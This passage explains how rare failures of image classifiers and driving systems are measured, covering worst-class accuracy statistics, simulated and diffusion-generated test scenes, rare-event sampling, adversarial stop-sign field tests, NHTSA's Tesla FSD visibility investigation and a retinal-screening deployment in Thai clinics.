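### The worst class

The classes in a test set can serve as the groups. *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes*, a paper from a 2022 ICML workshop, argues that average accuracy does not fully describe performance even on a fixed test set, since a generally accurate classifier may do unexpectedly badly on particular classes. It proposes several worst-case scores that need no new data. Some of these scores also use broader categories, to detect a classifier that is exceptionally poor at, say, every kind of vehicle.

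*Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (2023) tested CLIP on ImageNet, giving it only the class names. CLIP classified 64.06% of the images correctly overall, but none in ten of the classes. Ambiguous names may explain some of these zeros. For example, ImageNet has two classes named "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine.

The accuracy of the worst class is often a poor way to compare classifiers, because it drops to zero too easily. *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) therefore uses worst-10 accuracy, the average of the ten lowest class accuracies, on a version of TinyImageNet in which some classes have few training images. Even this was 0.00% for a conventionally trained network whose average accuracy over all classes was about 26%.

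### The lowest of a thousand noisy scores

ImageNet's validation set has 1,000 classes with 50 images each. Imagine a classifier whose true accuracy is exactly 80% in every class, so that no class is worse than another. The number of correct answers in a class varies by chance around 40, and the standard error of the class's accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{50}}\approx 5.7\ \text{percentage points}.$$

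For one class, 30 or fewer correct answers are very unlikely, with a probability of about 0.09%. But there are 1,000 classes, and the chance that at least one of them does this badly is

$$1-(1-0.00093)^{1000}\approx 61\%.$$

The lowest observed class accuracy will therefore be about 60%, and about 14 classes will score 66% or less. A report on the "worst class" would describe a 20-point weakness that doesn't exist.

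The bias depends on the number and size of the groups. With four groups of 600 images and a true accuracy of 60% in each, the lowest observed accuracy would be only about 2 points too low on average. Waterbirds has four groups, so the bias affects it much less than it affects a ranking of 1,000 classes.

One remedy is to require stronger evidence before calling a class weak. Testing each class at a threshold of 0.005% keeps the chance of any false alarm among 1,000 classes below 5%. In the example, only a class with 27 or fewer correct answers out of 50 would then count as evidence of a true accuracy below 80%. CLIP's zeros easily meet this standard, since even at this threshold, no correct answers in 50 images implies a true accuracy below about 18%. But the strict threshold misses most moderate weaknesses. A class with a true accuracy of 60% would have only a 23% chance of being flagged.

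The other remedy is a held-out check, which uses some images to choose the worst class and different images to measure it. If the engineer ranks the classes on 25 images each and measures the lowest one on its other 25, the second measurement will average 80%, the correct value, but with a standard error of 8 points. Measuring the ten lowest classes together reduces the standard error to about 2.5 points.

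When the classes really do differ, the held-out figure tends to be higher than the true minimum, because the class that looked worst in the first half may not be the true worst. The plain minimum tends to be lower than the true minimum. Reporting both gives the reader a rough range, although in a single test either number can land on the wrong side of the true minimum by chance.

Small groups are also a problem outside ImageNet. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) found that real test data can, by chance, severely overestimate or underestimate a classifier's performance on a subgroup. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of patient records, found no method that consistently improved on ordinary training for the worst subgroup, but it warns that its subgroups may have been too small to reveal a difference.

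### The worst group above a minimum size

Li, Namkoong and Xia proposed a score that needs no list of groups. The user chooses a set of attributes $Z$, such as region, year and cloudiness, and a minimum group size $\alpha$, such as 20% of the images. Let $\mu(z)$ be the classifier's average loss on images with attributes $z$. The score is the highest average loss of any group that $Z$ can describe and that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the images:

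$$W_\alpha=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}_\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\mu(z)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ is the set of such groups. The maximum equals the tail risk of $\mu(Z)$, so the worst group consists of the images whose attributes have the highest average losses.

Suppose the attributes divide a test set into ten equal cells, with error rates of 20%, 25%, 30%, 30%, 35%, 40%, 45%, 45%, 60% and 70%. The overall error rate is 40%. The worst group with at least 20% of the images consists of the last two cells and has a score of 65%. For groups with at least half of the images, the worst score is 52%. If a user can accept an error rate of up to 52%, every group with at least half of the images is acceptable. Li, Namkoong and Xia call the smallest group size for which this holds a certificate of robustness.

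The groups must be defined by attributes so that the search covers only groups someone could describe. If any set of images could be a group, the worst 20% in this example would all be misclassified, and the error rate would be 100%. The same would be true of any classifier that is wrong at least 20% of the time.

With many attributes, most combinations have too few images for a direct average. The estimate therefore has two stages:

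1. Divide the test images into two parts.
2. On the first part, train a separate model to predict the classifier's loss from the attributes alone.
3. On the second part, select the share $\alpha$ of images with the highest predicted losses, and average those predictions.
4. Add the average difference between the actual and the predicted losses of the selected images.

After the last step, the predictions largely cancel out and the result is close to the actual average loss of the selected images. This is a form of held-out check because it uses one part of the data to find the bad group and the other to measure it. It avoids mistaking noise for a failing group, but it can still miss one if the attributes don't capture what makes images difficult or if the predictor learns the pattern badly. The selected images will then be easier than the true worst group, and the score will be too favourable.

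On the satellite images, the worst-subpopulation score was a better guide than average loss to which classifier would do best on later images. Among the four classifiers, the DenseNet trained for invariance had the lowest average loss on the older images, 2.44 compared with 2.78 for the CLIP-based one. But the CLIP-based classifier had a better worst-subpopulation score on the same images, and its advantage grew as the groups got smaller. On the later images, the CLIP-based classifier had the lowest loss, 2.84 overall and 3.08 in Africa, where the invariant DenseNet's loss was 4.46.

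This result is encouraging, but it involves only one choice among four classifiers, and earlier work had already shown that CLIP-based models do well on this dataset. The score also covers only groups within the data used to compute it. Images from 2016 to 2018 can differ from every group of images from before 2014, so a good certificate on the earlier images doesn't guarantee an upper limit on the loss for the later ones.

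### Finding failing groups automatically

Other methods also do without the attributes and look for patterns in the images themselves. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) represents each image as a point in a space where similar images lie close together. For each class, it then fits a linear classifier (a support vector machine) to separate the images the original classifier got right from those it got wrong. If the errors share some feature, such as an unusual background, they should lie mainly on one side of the dividing line. The method uses distance from this line to rank the images by expected difficulty.

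In one test with a known problem, the researchers added light noise to 10% of ImageNet's training images and half of its test images. The ranking picked out the noisy images more reliably than the original classifier's confidence did, but the images it ranked as hardest within a class were not always noisy. A person who looked only at the top of the list might therefore have missed that noise was the problem.

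An automatic search also makes the statistical problem worse, because it can consider far more groupings than ImageNet's 1,000 classes and people easily see a common theme in a handful of pictures. A suspected group needs a written description, such as "dragonflies on a person's hand", before anyone tests it. Engineers can then collect new photographs that fit the description, without looking at the classifier's answers, and measure its accuracy on them.

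## Searches of simulated and generated scenes

Photographing a suspected failure takes time, and some scenes, such as a bus lying on its side, are rare or dangerous to stage. A renderer, a program that computes an image from a description of a three-dimensional scene, can produce them on demand. Pose, lighting, background and camera position become numbers that an engineer can adjust. If $w$ stands for these settings, $R(w)$ for the resulting image and $\pi$ for the assumed distribution of the settings, the failure probability is

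$$p=\Pr_{w\sim\pi}\big[f(R(w))\neq y\big].$$

The engineer puts the object into the simulated scene and so knows the correct class $y$ in advance. Image generators, which make pictures from a written prompt, offer similar control, but the picture may not match the prompt.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 three-dimensional models of objects and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that the classifier Inception-v3 recognised in ordinary poses. Most were vehicles. Inception-v3 had 77.45% accuracy on ImageNet and labelled 83.2% of ordinary views of the 30 objects correctly. The researchers then rotated each object at random about three axes, moved it to a random position in the camera's view, and rendered it on a plain grey background at three levels of lighting. For the median object, the classifier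 labelled 3.09% of these images correctly. Rotating an object by 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the classifier recognised was typically enough to cause an error.

A pose consists of only six numbers, so even a random search finds errors easily. A search that estimated a gradient by changing each number slightly worked better. It made the classifier predict a wrong class chosen in advance in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search.

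The error rate of about 97% depends on the choice of $\pi$, which made every rotation equally likely and included objects far from the camera. If 99% of the images in use showed ordinary views and 1% showed random poses, the overall error rate would be 17.6%, and the random poses would contribute only one percentage point of it. Alcorn and colleagues regard classification from arbitrary poses as an ill-posed task.

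They also tested whether the failures transfer to other models, using 1,350 images of each object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet misclassified a median of 99.9% of them, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. The AlexNet result is weak evidence of transfer, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses in another experiment. The result for YOLOv3, a network that locates and labels objects, is more informative. On the 13 objects it could be expected to know, YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the images Inception-v3 had misclassified, but on only 19% of a sample Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence.

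Training AlexNet on rendered poses of 30 objects reduced its error on new poses of those objects to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, its error was still 89.2%. Low error on the training objects is therefore little evidence that a classifier has learned to handle unusual poses in general.

Failures can also depend on a combination of settings. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built a tool that varies several settings together and used it to test a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The network usually recognised an orange enlarged to twice its size, but not in front of one brightly lit mountain landscape. In another test, they filled a coffee mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network gave the same answer for every mixture from only 20.7% of the viewpoints.

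### Hard test images from diffusion models

Three-dimensional models are expensive to collect for hundreds of classes. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step under the guidance of a text prompt, needs only the name of the object. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, used one called Stable Diffusion to build a test set:

1. They combined 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, in prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field".
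2. They kept only the images that four models all misclassified. Three of these were versions of CLIP and the fourth was a ResNet-50.
3. Graduate students checked the remaining images first. Then 679 crowdworkers picked out those whose main object they could recognise as the stated class, or that could serve the same function. Their agreement was 91.09%.

The final set has 4,835 images. The table shows how accuracy fell for four models that had no part in the selection.

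| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.66% | 12.64% | 55.0 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 72.14% | 12.00% | 60.1 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 67.95% | 21.90% | 46.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.08% | 71.95% | 17.1 |

LLaVA-1.5 had an easier task than the others. It chose between the correct class and one wrong class, so guessing would have scored 50%.

Before the selection, a larger CLIP model classified 94% to 96% of the generated images correctly, compared with 74.64% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. A classifier can therefore look much better or much worse on images from the same generator than on photographs, depending on which images the researchers keep, so the final score, like ImageNet-A's, is not a failure rate.

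The human check in step 3 matters because a classifier also appears to fail when the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, applied the four-model rule to ImageNet's validation photographs, which other researchers had relabelled by hand. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the photographs and for 41.4% of those that all four models failed on. These figures imply that the rule selected about 40% of the wrongly labelled photographs and about 7% of the correctly labelled ones.

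Guo's test does not measure label errors in ImageNet-D, a set of generated images that people checked. Such checks seem to vary in how much they help. Guo estimates that 10% of the labels in ImageNet-A are wrong, no more than in ordinary ImageNet. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label, even though its makers had removed 2,280 images with debatable labels.

Automatic checks can introduce a bias of their own. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, generated images in which snow or another change increases gradually, by adding a scaled correction to the diffusion model's weights:

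$$\theta^{*}=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{shift}}.$$

At $s=0$ the image is unchanged, and a larger $s$ makes the change stronger. The smallest $s$ at which the classifier errs is the image's failure point. If $s$ is too large, the object may disappear or turn into something else. Without a filter, these invalid images stay in the test and can count as errors. A common filter based on CLIP removed 90% of the invalid images, but also 36% of the valid ones. Many of the valid images it removed were hard, so a ResNet-50 lost less accuracy on the remaining images than on images checked by people. A filter by Dünkel and colleagues, which also compares each image with its unaltered version, removed 88% of the invalid images and 12% of the valid ones, and its results were close to those of the human check.

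### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

If failures are rare, running most simulated scenes is wasted effort because they cause none. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a network to predict which scenes are likely to cause a failure. They tested agents, which choose a sequence of actions, rather than image classifiers. One agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body and failed if the body fell over.

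The fully trained humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 runs, far too rarely to provide enough training examples for a predictor. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on failures of earlier versions of the same agent, recorded during its training. This works only if the earlier versions fail in situations similar to those in which the final one fails. The predictor can overstate every failure probability by the same factor without affecting the results, because the method uses only the relative risk of different starting conditions.

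Let $g(w)$ be the predicted probability of failure from starting condition $w$. The estimate is a form of importance sampling:

1. Draw a starting condition from $\pi$, and accept it with probability $\sqrt{g(w)}$. Otherwise, draw again.
2. Run the agent, and set $c=1$ if it fails and $c=0$ if it doesn't.
3. After $n$ runs, weight the failures to undo the selection:

$$\hat p=\frac{Z}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{\sqrt{g(w_i)}},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}\big[\sqrt{g(w)}\big].$$

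Computing $Z$ requires running only the predictor, which takes little compute. Uesato and colleagues prove that the square root gives the smallest variance when the predictor is exact and the outcome from a given start is partly random.

Suppose 1% of the starts are hard and the agent fails from them once in 100 runs, while from the rest it fails once in a million. With an exact predictor, half of the runs begin from hard starts instead of 1%, and the estimate needs about 26 times fewer runs than plain sampling for the same precision. With an inaccurate predictor, the estimate is still unbiased as long as $g$ is above zero wherever the agent can fail. But if $g$ is far too low for some dangerous starts, most estimates will be too low, as when importance sampling misses a failure region.

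The table gives the median number of runs needed to find one failure and the number needed to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% reliability.

| Task | Plain sampling | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the probability, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
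| Estimate the probability, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The savings are much smaller for estimation because an accurate probability requires samples from every kind of failure, while finding one failure requires only one dangerous start. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Plain sampling couldn't rank 36 of them because they never failed. The predictor-guided test found failures in the weaker versions, and the version selected with it was over three times as reliable as the one selected with plain sampling.

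### Rare-event simulation of a driving system

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues tested a whole driving system, in which a network turns camera images and laser measurements into steering and speed commands. The simulation covered about 2 km of a Californian motorway with five other cars. The researchers trained models of the other drivers on recorded traffic, and set distributions for the cars' starting positions, directions and speeds. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during a drive.

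To produce more dangerous drives, they simulated 1,000 drives and shifted the sampling distribution towards the settings of the most dangerous 1%. They repeated this 20 times, then drew 50,000 drives from the final distribution and weighted the results as in ordinary importance sampling. In the dangerous drives, the other cars tended to box in the tested car, and the cars behind it tended to drive faster.

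Across all experiments, the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous drives as plain sampling. The gain in precision was less consistent. For the camera-based system, the standard error was less than half that of plain sampling at the strictest of four danger thresholds, but slightly larger at the loosest. All four estimates were lower than those from plain sampling. At one threshold, the method estimated 1.9 dangerous drives in 10,000, while plain sampling estimated 4.3, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. The difference may be due to chance, but rare-event methods tend to underestimate.

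The sampling mathematics also applies to image classifiers, since it requires only adjustable settings, an assumed distribution and a test for failure. Early versions of a classifier, saved during training, could replace the weaker agents. Multilevel splitting can search the scene settings too, because the gap between a classifier's scores for the correct class and the strongest wrong class shows how close each image is to an error. The agents of Uesato and colleagues did not provide such a measure.

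The reported savings do not carry over, because they depend on how rare the failures are and how well a predictor can locate them. A collision probability is also not a classifier's error rate, since a car may brake in time even if its classifier misclassifies several frames, or crash even if it classifies every frame correctly.

### Whether rendered failures recur in photographs

Leclerc and colleagues checked their simulator by recreating some of its scenes with real objects. They scanned a room and several objects, and found five rendered scenes of each object that the ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it misclassified. They then photographed the real objects in the same positions and from matching angles. The network was right on both the photograph and the rendering, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. Agreement was higher for objects such as a bowl and a sandal than for a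 metal hammer and drill, whose reflections are hard to render. Half the scenes were failures, so unrelated results would have agreed only about 50% of the time. The 85% agreement is therefore good evidence that many of the simulated failures are real.

Alcorn and colleagues compared 56 photographs with renderings in the same pose and on the same background. Inception-v3 gave both images the same label in 71.43% of the pairs. The researchers also collected 150 photographs that the network had misclassified and rendered matching scenes. When the photograph showed an unusual view, the network misclassified 98.3% of the renderings. It also misclassified about 97% of random poses, so this result is limited evidence that the simulation reproduces real failures. When the photograph looked like an ordinary ImageNet picture, the network classified about 45% of the renderings correctly, so the simulation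 did not reproduce those failures.

### How an unrealistic simulator biases a failure probability

Let $a$ be the share of simulated failures that recur in matching photographs, and $b$ the share of simulated successes that turn into failures. If the simulator produces each kind of scene as often as it occurs in reality, then

$$p_{\text{real}}=a\,p_{\text{sim}}+b\,(1-p_{\text{sim}}).$$

If the 85% agreement holds for both failures and successes, then $a=0.85$ and $b=0.15$. A simulated failure probability of 90% then corresponds to a real one of 78%, so the simulator overestimates the risk, but a simulated probability of 1% corresponds to a real one of 15.7%, which is a large underestimate. When simulated failures are rare, the real probability depends almost entirely on $b$.

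In routine scenes, $b$ is probably well below 15%, but it has to be measured. By the rule of three, to support a claim that $b$ is below 1 in 10,000, the classifier must make no errors on about 30,000 photographs of scenes it handled correctly in simulation. An engineer with that many representative photographs could estimate the failure probability from them directly. Simulation is therefore much better for finding failures, which a few photographs can confirm, than for proving that failures are rare.

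The assumed distribution $\pi$ can also be wrong. An importance sampling estimate is "unbiased" only for the failure probability under $\pi$, which may differ from the real one. If hard starts in the earlier example make up 3% of real cases instead of the assumed 1%, the true failure probability is about three times the estimate, and adding more runs does not correct this. If $\pi$ contains too many hard cases, the estimate is too high. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their probability is meaningful only if the traffic model is accurate, and note that their recordings of human drivers do not show how people react to autonomous cars. They add that the search can still find dangerous situations when the model is wrong.

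Fitting the generator to the intended use can reduce both problems. Dünkel and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 classified 68% of ordinary Stable Diffusion images correctly, and that the same ResNet-50 classified 74% correctly after they adjusted the generator's prompts to resemble ImageNet. The six-point difference therefore came from the generator. For road scenes, *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses a diffusion model further trained on real driving images. But a generator fitted to recorded images can have the same gaps as the recordings. If they contain no night-time fog, the generator may seldom produce any, and the failure probability will leave out most of the errors that such fog causes.

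## Field tests and incident records

Outside the laboratory, a classifier is usually one part of a larger system. In a car, for example, software has to find a road sign in the camera image before the classifier can label it. The same sign appears in many frames, and the driver may notice a mistake in time. Evidence about such systems comes from field tests, in which researchers create the difficult inputs themselves, and from records of failures in ordinary use.

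### Altered stop signs in 2017

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) tested whether altering a stop sign could make a classifier label it as a speed limit sign. The researchers trained two classifiers and had full access to both. The first covered 17 kinds of US sign and had 91% accuracy on its test set. The second covered German signs, with US stop signs in place of the German ones, and had 95.7% accuracy. The stickers they used were plainly visible but resembled graffiti, which most people ignore.

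For the stationary test, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by test, they mounted a smartphone on a car and filmed from about 250 feet away until the car passed the sign, driving at up to 20 mph on a straight road. The classifier then labelled every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the wrong class that the researchers had chosen.

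| Classifier and alteration | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|
| US signs, poster covering the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| US signs, abstract stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| US signs, stickers resembling graffiti | 66.7% | – |
| German signs, abstract stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

The US classifier labelled every unaltered stop sign correctly in the same tests, so the alterations caused the errors.

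Researchers disagreed at the time about whether such attacks could still work when distance and angle changed. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts that Lu and colleagues claimed in 2017 that they were hard to achieve under realistic conditions, and that two other teams, including the one behind the stop signs, soon demonstrated working attacks. The drive-by results are good evidence against the general claim, but the test covered few oblique views. The camera was up to 60 degrees to the side at 5 feet, up to 15 degrees at 20 feet, and straight in front of the sign from 25 feet onwards. The graffiti stickers failed in five of the 15 positions, all within 10 feet, and in four of those the classifier correctly labelled the sign "stop".

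Lu and colleagues' second objection, which was harder to answer, was that a car needs a detector, which finds the sign in the whole picture as well as labelling it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), they tested leading detectors on the altered signs, using data shared by Eykholt and colleagues, and the attack failed. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped every image by hand so that the sign was framed as it had been when they designed the stickers. With partly random crops, the abstract stickers produced the intended wrong class in 70% of images for the US classifier and 60% for the German one. Counting any wrong label, the rates were 90% and 100%. Eykholt and colleagues reported that a later version of the attack also worked on a detector.

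A laboratory attack would have suggested that a physical attack could succeed, because conventionally trained networks have almost no robust accuracy against digital attacks. However, nobody could have predicted the 84.8% figure from robust accuracy at 8/255, because black and white stickers change some pixels by far more than that budget allows. Accuracy on ordinary test images was above 90% for both networks and gave no indication of the vulnerability.

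### Four commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. Its altered speed-limit signs, made without access to the network, consistently fooled one car's perception system in real driving. Because the result comes from a single car, it doesn't show whether other cars share the weakness.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference. The cars were from the 2023 and 2024 model years and came from four of these five brands: Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the paper does not identify which car gave which result.

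The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the system, including the one from 2017. They designed each attack on two publicly available detectors and then tried it on the cars, whose networks they could not inspect. They ran the tests at 5 mph, in sunshine, on an empty rooftop car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, that is, before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed-limit sign. The three attacks and two detectors gave six set-ups for each sign that a car could recognise, and the team ran each set-up three times.

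| Car and sign | Set-ups that hid the sign | Remembers signs it has detected |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 0 of 6 | no |
| Car 2, stop | 2 of 6 | yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |

Two of the 30 set-ups worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. In the original papers, the same attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% on networks other than the ones they were designed on.

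The laboratory rates did not rank the attacks correctly. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8% in its original paper, where it also fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in every run on these four cars. The 2017 attack had the lowest laboratory rate, 18.9%, and was one of the two that worked.

Even if the three runs are independent, three failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate up to 63%. The runs are enough to rule out near-perfect reliability for any of the 28 set-ups under these conditions, but too few to establish that the cars are secure against them.

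Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the US cars with sign recognition sold in 2023. That share looks too high for a minimum because it includes five brands, though they tested four, and assumes that every model of a brand behaves like the one they tested. If the untested brand is Toyota, the largest of the five, excluding it lowers the share to about 19%.

### How a memory for signs changes the result

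To find out why the attacks did so badly, the researchers parked each car in front of an ordinary sign, showed the sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

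This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Divide the approach to a sign into $m$ periods, each just long enough for the car to detect a sign and store it. Let $h_j$ be the probability that an attack hides a real sign throughout period $j$, and $a_j$ the probability that another attack makes the car detect a sign that doesn't exist. Then, if the periods are independent,

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}h_j,\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j).$$

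With five periods, an attack that hides the sign 80% of the time in each period succeeds overall 33% of the time. A fake sign that the car detects 20% of the time in each period succeeds overall 67% of the time.

Wang and colleagues applied this correction to the three attacks, using printed stop signs photographed outdoors at up to 30 metres. The table compares the usual laboratory score, which averages success over all distances, with the estimate for a car that remembers signs. RP2 is the 2017 attack.

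| Attack | Known network: average | Known network: with memory | Six other networks: average | Six other networks: with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack that looks strong on average can fail if it is weak over one stretch of road. On the known network, FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames at distances under 5 metres but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres, where a car that stores the signs it detects would almost certainly have stored this one.

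The corrected average for other networks, 12.6%, is much closer to the 6.67% measured on the cars, and Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. But memory cannot explain every failure, because all six set-ups failed on Car 1, which has no such memory. The only car that any attack fooled does have it. Differences between the commercial networks and the public detectors must therefore account for at least some of the failures.

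The formula for hiding a sign probably also underestimates the attacker's chances. Neighbouring frames look alike, so an attack that works in one period is likely to work in the next, which makes the true probability of success higher than the product of the per-period probabilities.

Test speed also affects the results. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the formula gives a success rate of about 9% at 5 mph and about two thirds at 30 mph. The car park tests may therefore have overstated how well the cars would resist the attack on a road.

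The field test also covered only attacks that hide signs, so the 28 failures are not evidence that these cars would ignore a fake sign. For fake signs, SIB's estimated success rate on other networks was 64.2% with memory, and 87.6% on the network it was designed for.

### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Camera systems can fail even when no one has tampered with the scene. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. FSD relies on cameras alone, and a driver must supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four crashes as grounds for the investigation. In each, a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged, and in one the car killed a pedestrian. The investigation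 covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

On 18 March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of a defect investigation. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla has a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the regulator reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

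Tesla began developing an update to this system in June 2024. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. The new stage of NHTSA's investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and the agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, which runs to October 2026, lists no recall resulting from the investigation. The investigation is an engineering analysis, which does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

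Laboratory scores could have given a general warning here too, because ImageNet-C includes fog and excessive brightness, and classifiers have long made more errors on such images. But the failure under investigation is a failure to detect that the camera image has become unreliable, and none of the scores in the earlier sections measures that. The outcome also depends on what the driver sees and hears. A 2024 update changed Tesla's warning from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the regulator has asked why.

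More specific laboratory scores would be much more useful. NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and for the numbers of correct and false alarms from the degradation detector. If Tesla measured these before the crashes, the answers could show whether the problem was predictable from its own tests.

### Crash counts without mileage

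Nine crashes prove that this kind of failure happens. They do not give its rate. If $k$ is the number of crashes on record, $E$ the number of miles driven with FSD in poor visibility, and $r$ the share of such crashes that reach the record, then the crash rate per mile is roughly

$$\lambda=\frac{k}{E\,r}.$$

Only the number of recorded crashes, $k$, is public. If every crash is on record, nine crashes in 10 million miles would be 0.9 per million miles, and nine in a billion miles would be 0.009. Random variation matters less than this hundredfold difference, because the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of crashes, given a count of nine, is about 4 to 17.

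The number of vehicles covered is not a substitute for $E$, because it includes cars whose owners seldom use FSD or never drive in fog. Total mileage has the same problem. NHTSA asks Tesla to justify its public statement that its global fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any situation, however rare. That rate is about 206 million miles a day, but it doesn't separate FSD from manual driving or fog from sunshine, and mileage without a count of failures is no evidence of safety. The regulator has requested monthly mileage for each driving mode since July 2024, but this still wouldn't show the share driven in poor visibility.

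The reporting share $r$ is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. Some reports also arrive late. Tesla did not report the fatal crash of November 2023 until June 2024. If only a third of the relevant crashes were recorded, the true rate would be three times the recorded one.

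Even the number of crashes is sometimes uncertain. In October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends reported that investigators had not confirmed that the system was active at impact. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report three further deadly crashes from federal filings and question how much the public can learn from redacted records. Autopilot is a separate Tesla product, so these three can't simply be added to the nine.

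A crash rate would still not measure how often the vision system fails, because the regulator's definition of a crash requires a physical impact and so leaves out every case in which an attentive driver braked in time. In one incident that Digital Trends describes, a driver said that FSD had failed to slow down for a level crossing in fog while a train was passing, and that he had swerved at the last moment. Drivers who take over earlier may never report anything. The vision system probably fails much more often than the crash record suggests, but the size of the difference can't be estimated from that record.

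It also can't show whether FSD is worse than a human driver. People crash in fog and glare too, and a fair comparison would need crash rates for both on similar roads in similar visibility.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

If a record includes the total number of cases, it can be used to calculate a rate. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google published *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a study of eleven clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, and a neural network graded the photographs for signs of diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In earlier tests on stored photographs, the network's sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it detected) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes it cleared) were both above 90%.

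The system rejected poor-quality photographs to avoid grading them incorrectly. In the first six months it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images it received. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken properly, and poor lighting spoiled many photographs. Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist, often at another site on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong in the photograph.

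This rate is far more informative than the crash count because the system logged every image, including the ones that caused no trouble. It still applies only to those clinics, cameras and months. It also measures refusals, which take up patients' time, rather than missed disease.

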